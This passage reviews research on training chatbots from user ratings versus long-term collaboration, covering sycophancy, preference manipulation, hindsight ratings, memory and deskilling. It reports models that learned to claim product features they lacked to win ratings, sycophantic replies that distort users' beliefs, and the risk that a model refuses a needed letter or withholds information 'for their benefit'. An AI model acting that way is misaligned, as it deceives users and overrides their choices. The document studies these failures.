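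In live comparisons, adding a reward model to the chatbot made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the share of new users who returned by more than 30%. Irvine and colleagues take these results as evidence of enjoyment, which is reasonable for an entertainment app, but they did not measure whether users were better off. A user may also keep writing because a problem remains unsolved or because the chatbot makes it hard to leave. In the conversations that Gooding and Grefenstette studied, extra turns were associated with lower satisfaction, so a longer conversation can indicate either enjoyment or dissatisfaction.

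The largest study of real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by researchers at Anthropic. The team used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for "disempowerment potential", which has three forms. The model may distort the user's beliefs, for instance by confirming a suspicion that colleagues are spying on them. It may replace the user's moral judgement, such as by calling a partner toxic. Or it may act in the user's place, such as by writing messages to a partner that the user sends unchanged.

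Severe cases were rare. The most common form, severely distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any form occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software. Beliefs usually became distorted gradually, as users sought confirmation, received it and built on it. Early turns could raise a final rating in this way, by changing what the user believes.

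Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This does not show that users would have disliked a more careful reply to the same message, since nobody rated one. The model's labels are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of the human label, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level error can turn mild into moderate.

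A controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again, but were less willing to repair the conflict.

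Developers don't have to train the model directly on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. Users appeared to favour disempowering replies, whereas the preference model did little to encourage or discourage them.

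### Whose preferences should count?

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops this assumption. In its decision process, each action can change both the situation and the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward $R_\theta$ depends on that state, so the person can judge the same action good in one state and bad in another.

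In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so the first showing has a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later showing has a reward of 100. If Bob's preferences at each moment determine the reward, the total reward for converting him is zero after two steps and positive from the third step on. If only his preferences at the end count, the total is positive after a single step, because by then he approves of what happened.

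A user's rating of a finished conversation is close to this second arrangement. Carroll and colleagues, who compare eight objectives, place standard RLHF there too, because raters judge a reply after reading it.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to change what the person wants |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
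| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the AI | It gives no credit for helping people improve on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with all influence on them forbidden | It may leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | It allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
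| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Serving the user's initial preferences may still cause harm, even though it seems the safest choice because the system gains nothing by changing them. A therapy chatbot that serves the client's first preferences may encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that the client would later have questioned. A system that serves initial preferences can also influence people by accident. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. Serving that ambition makes him a poet, which changes his preferences so that he wishes he weren't one.

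The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, allows some influence. It requires that the policy be at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every state the person could reach:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other beats by some standards without losing by others. For Bob, only inaction passes, because the unconverted Bob objects to every conspiracy theory.

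Changing the horizon does not solve the problem either. For a simple class of cases with one irreversible change, Carroll and colleagues prove that influencing someone is optimal over a long enough horizon if the average real-time reward afterwards is higher than it could ever be without the influence. But a short horizon is also risky, because a system that doesn't look ahead will ignore later losses, such as the trust a user loses after clicking on clickbait. Multi-turn training can therefore be expected to discourage flattery only if users see through it by turn five, and to encourage it otherwise.

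Carroll and colleagues use toy examples in which the designer knows every possible preference and how each action changes it. This strengthens their negative conclusion, because the objectives have problems even with information that no real developer has.

### Asking after the consequences

One response is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the conversation, a simulated user acts on the advice and a language model generates the likely outcome. The evaluator learns this outcome before giving a rating. In the tenant's case, the simulation might show that the flat is still cold two weeks later, and the evaluator would then rate the chatbot lower for its assurance.

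The model that simulates the outcome must not see the conversation. Otherwise the chatbot could raise its rating by making the simulation optimistic, just as it could by making the user optimistic. If the simulation is wrong for other reasons, it adds error to the ratings, but the chatbot can't exploit that error by misleading the user.

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. A customer needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and can learn about three products only by asking the chatbot. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product without the feature. If they buy one with the feature, utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product gives 1. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers' decisions, the outcomes and the ratings. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with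 ratings converted to the same scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |

When trained on immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked. Customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. PPO led to slightly higher satisfaction than DPO but lower true utility. Hindsight ratings still helped when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, giving a true utility of 0.12 under PPO.

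Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
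| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were practically the same, so a trial like the one OpenAI ran would have found no reason to prefer either version.

Liang and colleagues tested hindsight under favourable conditions. They assigned each participant a requirement, and a single fact determined whether the purchase met it. The participants spent no money of their own, and the chatbot's answers were written in advance. The researchers acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

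Their theory has a similar limit, because the proof assumes that the person's preferences are fixed, and Carroll and colleagues reject that assumption. Under that assumption, they bound the error from consequences that occur after the simulation ends. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the bound is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 simulated steps and 0.05 after 50.

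### Telling teaching from manipulation

Changing what people believe and want is not always wrong. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main purpose of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot. Suppose the tenant plans to stop paying rent, and the chatbot warns that this could lead to eviction. The tenant drops the plan but is annoyed. A chatbot that agreed with the plan might get a higher rating that evening, but after seeing a simulated eviction notice, the tenant would probably prefer the warning. In such cases, ratings given in hindsight reward honest persuasion as well as penalising deception.

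This works because the consequences show who was right, but some false beliefs are never tested that way. Among the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, those in which users had visibly adopted a false belief received more approval than average. In the December sample, most of these users kept believing it even after acting on it. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values received much less approval than average. Typically, these users had sent a message written by the chatbot and wished they hadn't. Part of that difference comes from the method, since the researchers used expressions of regret to identify these cases. Still, it fits the idea that hindsight protects people when a bad result is visible, such as an angry reply from an ex-partner, but does little for someone who takes every event as further proof of a conspiracy.

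Ratings given in hindsight can also miss what would have happened if the user had chosen differently. People whom the booking chatbot learned to talk out of travelling have no bad trip to report. In the shop study, people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. A simulation could show them the purchase or trip they missed, but its designers would have to build in that comparison.

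The hardest case is when the model changes what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her, and she ends up content with her old diet. She would approve in hindsight, as would a pupil who disliked mathematics, had a good teacher and now enjoys it. In both cases the earlier self might have objected and the later self is pleased, so we cannot use their ratings to distinguish the teacher's influence from the assistant's. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their example of Bob, where the influence can seem desirable if a different story is attached to the same states and rewards.

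Telling such cases apart requires evidence about how the change came about, such as whether the chatbot told the truth and mentioned the risks. The grader used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly does this by checking the user's claim instead of asking whether the user was pleased. It matched expert judgements on 93% of 99 test cases. But it has no facts for checking claims based on faith or values.

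Consent is another kind of evidence. The pupil may have chosen the course, and Alice asked in advance for help resisting her own later wishes. But when she then asks for fast food and tells the assistant to forget her earlier instruction, it still has to decide which request to follow.

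## Why a preferred conversation is not the same as good collaboration over time

A user can rate only what has happened by the end of a conversation, even if nobody has flattered or misled them. If the tenant comes back next week to write another letter, part of the first conversation's value comes after the rating. Collaboration over time means work across many conversations, judged by what the person and the model achieve together and by how the person fares.

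Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that developers should train models for good collaboration over time instead of for preferences alone. It is a position paper without experiments, based on a workshop of 70 researchers in September 2025. They describe a programmer who at first accepts an assistant's code quickly, checks it more carefully after some errors, and relaxes again once the assistant proves reliable. The amount of explanation the programmer wants depends on this history, which a comparison between two isolated replies leaves out.

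### Two objectives

Chen and colleagues contrast the single-turn objective, which maximises the average learned reward $\hat r(x,y)$ of separate replies, with a collaborative one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^*\big(x_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{AI};\, \tau_{<t}\big)\right].$$

Here $a_t^H$ is what the person does at step $t$, such as checking or editing code, $a_t^{AI}$ is what the model does, and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything before that step. The joint reward $r^*$ scores the two actions together.

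The contrast looks large partly because it starts from single-turn training. Multi-turn RLHF would have the collaborative objective if its trajectory $\tau$ covered months of work and its reward $R(\tau)$ were the sum above. Chen and colleagues criticise multi-turn RLHF more narrowly, for still mainly optimising conversational preferences.

People's preferences between conversations are an incomplete measure of good collaboration for four reasons. Training doesn't count effects that appear after the conversation ends. People may like a conversation more or less than its results deserve. A person can get a good result without learning anything. Finally, people who work together for a long time develop conventions, such as what "the usual format" means, which have little value within a single conversation.

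### An assistant that starts out worse

Suppose the tenant starts writing one letter a week for neighbours and can choose between two assistants, a writer and a coach. The writer produces the whole letter, which always scores 80 out of 100 for quality. The coach asks the tenant for a draft and comments on it. The first coached letter scores only 70, but each one after that scores 3 points higher than the last as the tenant learns.

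| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Coach | 70 | 73 | 76 | 79 | 82 | 85 | 88 | 91 |
| Coach's lead in total | −10 | −17 | −21 | −22 | −20 | −15 | −7 | +4 |

The tenant's letters are worse with the coach for the first four weeks, and the coach's total score is higher only from the eighth week. If the reward covers only a single conversation, the first coached session earns 70 points and gets no credit for later letters. Ratings from week five would favour the coach, but training would then credit that week's replies for a skill the tenant had learned earlier.

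Over eight weeks, coaching the tenant in week one instead of writing the letter lowers that week's score by 10 points and raises the score of each of the seven later letters by 3, a net gain of 11. This holds only if the coaching continues, because a letter written for the tenant doesn't draw on the tenant's skill. One week of coaching followed by seven of writing loses 10 points overall.

Chen and colleagues also define complementarity, which means that two partners achieve more together than either would alone:

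$$r^*(x_t, a_t^H, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t}) > \max\big(r^*(x_t, a_t^H, \varnothing; \tau_{<t}),\; r^*(x_t, \varnothing, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t})\big).$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that one partner does nothing. If the tenant's first draft is worth 60 without comments, and comments without a draft are worth nothing, the first coached letter passes this test. But the formula keeps the model's action fixed when it removes the person's, so it doesn't compare the coached letter with one the model could have written itself. Under that stricter test, the coached letters fail until week five. Both versions evaluate one step at a time, so they can't account for later gains that justify an early loss.

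The writer is a better choice than the coach for a tenant who needs only one letter or doesn't want to get better at writing them.

### Remembering how someone likes to work

A model can build up conventions by keeping notes. In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) tested how useful such notes are with 100 simulated users. Each user had three preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as putting the key points at the end. Each user brought 20 problems from each of five sets, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and medicine, and worked on one problem per session. After each session, the assistant wrote down what it had learned about the user, and it read these notes in later sessions. The notes averaged 216 tokens, compared with about 21,700 for the full transcripts.

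The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over the five sets. A reminder is a message in which the user insists on a preference.

| Condition | Problems solved | Reminders per session |
|---|---|---|
| User has no special preferences | 62.3% | |
| User has preferences, assistant has no memory | 41.8% | 2.98 |
| User has preferences, assistant keeps notes | 46.4% | 1.96 |
| Assistant knows the preferences from the start | 46.3% | 1.61 |

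Notes helped as much as direct knowledge of the preferences, but recovered less than a quarter of the 20 points lost when users had preferences. Much of the remaining loss is probably because the assistant has difficulty following a known preference while also solving the problem. The simulated user adds to the loss by ignoring correct help given in the wrong style. Mehri and colleagues chose this rule to isolate the effect of preferences, and acknowledge that real people might use the help anyway.

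They also trained two smaller models to write better notes. Qwen-2.5-7B solved 36.2% of problems without notes, 35.2% with notes before training, and 39.6% with notes after training. The reward came from a judge that checked whether the notes covered every preference the user had insisted on in that session, so training didn't depend on seeing whether the notes were useful in the next one. This shortcut works when the designer knows in advance what will be useful later. The user's own reminders provide a list of preferences, but there is no similar list of what the tenant has begun to understand about writing letters.

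In the user study, 19 people with computing or engineering backgrounds worked with an assistant for three sessions in each of four conditions. The table shows their average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Tasks and assistant | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with memory | 3.42 | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| Coding, without memory | 3.79 | 2.74 | 2.63 |
| Mixed tasks, with memory | 3.63 | 3.79 | 4.26 |
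| Mixed tasks, without memory | 3.37 | 3.21 | 2.53 |

A study of one session would have found no advantage for memory on coding, and the CollabLLM trial with 201 people lasted only one session. But the 12 sessions in this study took about an hour and a half in total, and the participants had to enforce preferences that the researchers gave them. The study is evidence that notes between sessions help. It did not measure the quality of the finished work or what the participants learned, and it provides little evidence about use over weeks.

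### Good results and well-liked partners

People don't always prefer the partner they get the best results with, even when both preference and results are easy to measure. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and may give only a few kinds of hint. Each person played four games with one AI partner and four with another, then rated them as teammates. Participants earned more money for higher scores, so they had a reason to care about results.

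The correlation between the team's score and the teamwork rating was 0.35. It fell to 0.20 after excluding the partner that moved at random, which almost everyone disliked. Scores therefore account for about 12% of the variation in ratings, or 4% without the random partner. Some of that drop is expected, since removing the worst player narrows the range of scores.

People reacted strongly to moves that looked senseless. When the random partner was excluded, an increase of one percentage point in moves where the AI discarded a card it knew to be playable was associated with a drop of 9 points on the 35-point teamwork scale. Siu and colleagues point out that a partner's move can look like a mistake when its benefit is too far ahead for a person to see. A coach's request that the tenant write the first paragraph could look like a mistake for the same reason.

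These partners were game-playing programs that could not talk, so the exact correlation won't carry over to chatbots. The players also weren't necessarily wrong to value a partner they could understand. But even in a game with a clear score and a shared goal, rewarding ratings would favour different partners than rewarding scores.

*Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares agents by how much more useful they become as the user puts in more work. If usefulness is plotted against user effort, the writer's curve is flat because nothing the tenant adds improves the letter, while the coach's curve rises. An earlier version, *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, used case studies and simulated evaluations to argue that leading agents often underperform in realistic work over several turns. A rising curve shows that an agent makes good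 use of the person's effort, but not that the person will be more capable next month.

### What people can do without the model

Controlled experiments have measured this last effect directly, though mostly over very short periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and let a randomly chosen group use GPT-5. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

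The first experiment excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could pass this filter with AI help. A second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, gives the better estimate because it used an unaided pretest instead. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

| Group in the second experiment | Solved without help |
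|---|---|
| No access to AI | 77% |
| Used AI mainly for answers | 65% |
| Used AI for hints or explanations | 76% |
| Had access but reported no use | 89% |

The groups had similar pretest results, but people chose how to use the assistant, so motivation may explain part of the pattern. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, and some may have stopped trying when they lost access to the assistant.

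*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a similar reversal in a larger school trial, in which about 1,000 pupils practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Access raised performance during practice by 48% but lowered results on a later unaided exam by 17%. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) adds that a tutor version with built-in scaffolding (support that leaves part of the work to the pupil) largely removed the harm. The loss therefore depends on how the assistant helps, which training could change.

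People may not notice when an assistant's help has no lasting benefit. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help improved people's play in a game while it was available but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Yet after those rounds, people who had received help rated their success higher than people who hadn't. Among 97 of those who had received help, people who played better with it tended to play worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Those who explained their thinking to the assistant in at least 40% of their messages did better unaided than the group that never had help, though this comparison wasn't randomised either.

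There is good evidence that help can replace practice, but so far little evidence that it causes lasting loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, against 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. The help may not have caused this gap, because people who expect to struggle are more likely to ask. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes a study that found neither skill loss nor learning. In several hospitals, the rate at which doctors detected certain growths without AI fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards, but that study was observational.

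### Learning another person's conventions

In *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) ask what a model must learn to cooperate with someone over a long time. They imagine a team lead teaching an assistant to be considerate towards colleagues, but the assistant keeps sending terse messages and dividing work unfairly. The colleagues stop mentioning their constraints, and the assistant never asks about them because this situation is rare in conversations between people, which makes it an example of covariate shift over weeks instead of turns.

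Their model is a game that two partners play $T$ times. In each round, both choose one of $N$ actions, and each partner's payoff depends on a private type $\theta_i$, such as a preference for directness. Çelikok and colleagues assume that people have two properties. The first is consistency, which limits a person's regret:

$$\frac{1}{T}\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[G(a, a_t^{-i};\theta_i) - G(a_t^{i}, a_t^{-i};\theta_i)\Big] \le \epsilon \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

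$G$ is the payoff, $a_t^i$ is the person's action and $a_t^{-i}$ is the partner's. In hindsight, no fixed action would have given the person a much higher payoff. The other property, compatibility, means that two members of the population get nearly the payoffs of an equilibrium when no other equilibrium is better for both of them.

Both assumptions matter. People who are only consistent may settle into inefficient habits, and recordings of them would contain nothing better to learn. If people are only compatible, they may punish one mistake for the rest of the game, so a model would have to imitate them perfectly. This soon becomes infeasible, because the right action depends on the whole history and the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

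Çelikok and colleagues propose imitating people only for the first $\tilde T$ rounds, long enough to learn the partner's type, and then committing to a suitable fixed strategy. A consistent partner will adapt to it. Success means low altruistic regret, the amount by which the partner's payoff falls short of the least favourable of those good equilibria. With $K$ recorded episodes, the bound contains a term for imitation error,

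$$\frac{N^{2(\tilde T+1)}\,|\Theta|\,\tilde T^2 \log K}{K},$$

where $|\Theta|$ is the number of types. Even with two actions, each extra round of imitation multiplies the first factor by four. Imitating 20 rounds instead of 5 multiplies it by about a billion, which explains why stopping early helps so much.

This is a theoretical result about small games, and it relies on recordings that include everyone's type, which real chat logs don't. The strategy also relies on the person adapting to the model. Çelikok and colleagues write of trying to "coerce" the partner, although for the partner's benefit. Because types never change, the theory covers a model learning a tenant's preferences but not a tenant becoming a better writer.

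### Limits on harm

A designer can limit how often the model does harm or fails to help, instead of maximising a joint reward. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) limits two kinds of error. Counterfactual harm occurs when the person already has the right answer and the AI leaves it out. A complementarity error occurs when the person lacks the right answer and the AI fails to supply it.

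In each round, the person proposes a set $H$ of possible answers, and the AI responds with its own set $C$. If the AI gives answer $y$ a probability $p(y)$, it includes the answer when

$$1 - p(y) \le \begin{cases} \tau & \text{if } y \in H,\\ \lambda & \text{if } y \notin H. \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is a threshold, not a trajectory. A high $\tau$ protects the person's own answers, and a high $\lambda$ adds more that the person has missed. After each problem, the program learns the right answer and adjusts the thresholds:

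$$\tau_{n+1} = \max\{0,\; \tau_n + \eta\,(E_n - \varepsilon)\},$$

where $E_n$ is 1 if harm occurred on problem $n$ and 0 otherwise, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted rate and $\eta$ the step size. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a harmful omission raises $\tau$ by 0.095 and a problem without one lowers it by 0.005. The same rule adjusts $\lambda$.

Noorani and colleagues prove that after $n$ problems the average rate of harm is at most $\varepsilon + (1+\eta)/(\eta n)$, whatever the person does. With the values above, this limit is 6.1% after 1,000 problems but 60% after 20, so the guarantee is weak for one person over a few sessions. In their study, 50 people each counted shapes in 20 pictures, seeing each picture for a second or less. Everyone assigned to the same version of the algorithm shared its thresholds.

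In one version, people abandoned a correct answer in 35.3% of trials when the AI had left it out and 5.1% when the AI had included it. In another, people who had missed the right answer found it in 35.8% of trials when the AI supplied it and 6.4% when it didn't. These gaps partly reflect how hard the pictures were, since an AI is more likely to go wrong on hard ones. But participants randomly assigned to the version with a looser limit on harm also abandoned correct answers more often, which supports a causal effect.

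The method limits what the AI leaves out of its list of answers, but it doesn't check the AI's written messages. It also needs the true answer after every problem, and the tenant's letters don't have one. If a person copied the AI's answer, the method would count that as a success, even if the person did no better alone the following week.

### A shared goal instead of a rating

Assistance games change what the model tries to maximise. The person and the assistant act in the same environment and share a reward that depends on a goal $\theta$ that only the person knows:

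$$J(\pi_H, \pi_{AI}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1} R\big(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^{AI};\theta\big)\right].$$

The assistant has a reason to find out the person's goal, and it gains nothing by persuading them that the job went well. Once the person's behaviour is fixed, the game reduces to the partially observable problem that Wang and colleagues used for hidden goals. It differs from RLHF mainly in where the reward comes from.

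*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied this to building houses in a version of Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. Both partners gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block. PPO mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training most of its blocks were wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to search ahead. With a simulated person, it built 27% of the house and reduced that person's building actions from 200 to 158, while the best PPO version built 7% of the house.

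Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. They gave 1.7 to an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper and 4.0 to the expert. The players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to single moves such as a step to the left. The simulated person was based on only 18 recorded games by five people.

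An assistance game for language models could use a set-up close to CollabLLM's, but without its ratings of interactivity. The reward would then leave out the person's learning. If $\theta$ describes only a finished letter, the writer will score higher in week one, and the coach will score higher over a long series of letters only because the letters improve. The tenant's skill would count for its own sake only if $\theta$ included it.

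### Would a longer horizon be enough?

A defender of multi-turn RLHF can accept all this evidence and still deny that it calls for a new kind of alignment. They could extend the trajectory to cover months, add the assistant's notes and the tenant's skill to the state, and replace the rating with a better measure of results. The definition of the Q-value would stay the same, and the methods from earlier sections would still apply.

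This is mathematically correct, despite an apparent counterexample in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025). That paper proves that a model trained with DPO or standard reinforcement learning is generally suboptimal when a partner's interventions alter its actions. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) makes a related point about groups that reinterpret an AI's suggestions. Both results concern models that are optimal for a problem without this influence. If the partner takes part in training, the influence becomes part of the transition $p$, and a multi-turn method can learn from it. Nath and Krishnaswamy's remedy uses PPO with an additional penalty. Both papers' experiments used only simulated groups.

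Discounting makes delayed benefits a harder problem than the formula suggests. Suppose the coach's letters reach 100 in week 11 and stay there. The coach then has the higher discounted total only if the discount factor is above about 0.79 per week. Jiang and colleagues used 0.9 per turn, or about 0.59 over a five-turn session. Even if the weekly sessions were joined into one long conversation, that discount factor would still favour the writer.

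Even without a discount, the model may never learn to coach. Q-values are calculated as if the current policy handles all later sessions, and coaching in week one raises later scores only if those sessions use the tenant's skill. Over 20 weeks, if the model coaches with probability $q$ in each later week, coaching in the first session lowers that session's score by 10 points and raises later scores by an expected total of $19 \times 3q = 57q$. Training will therefore discourage it unless the model already coaches at least 18% of the time. Clarifying questions are hard to learn for a similar reason, but the model has to use the answer a minute later rather than week after week.

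Collecting data over weeks also takes many people and a long time. If each letter's quality varies by chance with a standard deviation of 15, the total over 20 weeks has a standard deviation of about 67. Starting to coach in week one rather than week two adds 20 points to that total. For this gap to be twice its standard error, about 90 people would have to try each option, which means 3,600 conversations over five months to evaluate one decision. By then the developer may have replaced the model, making the data off-policy. Some people would also have left. If one in five of those remaining gave up after each of the four weeks in which the coach was worse, only 41% would be left, and they would probably be the most patient.

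Simulated users could supply weeks of conversation in minutes, but they would have to learn, forget and lose trust as people do. Mehri and colleagues kept their simulated users' preferences fixed and list changing preferences as future work. Suh and colleagues found that, even for single conversations, the choice of simulator determined whether people preferred the trained assistant. Errors in simulating how a person learns would build up over 20 sessions.

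A better reward also has to be based on something measurable. *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark of professionals' long projects with AI agents, tests whether a model can recover the professionals' ratings from a record of the work. If it can, the model could supply rewards during a project instead of after it. But a record of joint work doesn't show what the person could do alone. Measuring that requires a test without the assistant, which takes people's time. Someone also has to decide how much the person's skill should count relative to the quality of the letters, and the tenant and the developer may disagree about that.

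That decision is riskier because the model can change its users. Chen and colleagues concede that a model rewarded for long-term results might influence people's trust and beliefs in ways they never agreed to, or withhold information for their supposed benefit. Rewarding the model for improving the tenant's unaided skill could teach it to refuse to write a letter that the tenant urgently needs. The problem of whose preferences should count therefore arises again, and the model now has more time to change those preferences.

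Developers could avoid training on months of data by using a substitute measure from within the conversation, as Mehri and colleagues did for notes. For example, they might reward hints over answers when a user has asked to learn. They could then randomly assign a few hundred people to the old or new assistant and compare the two groups some weeks later, both on work done with the assistant and on work done alone. None of the multi-turn training methods described so far has been tested this way.
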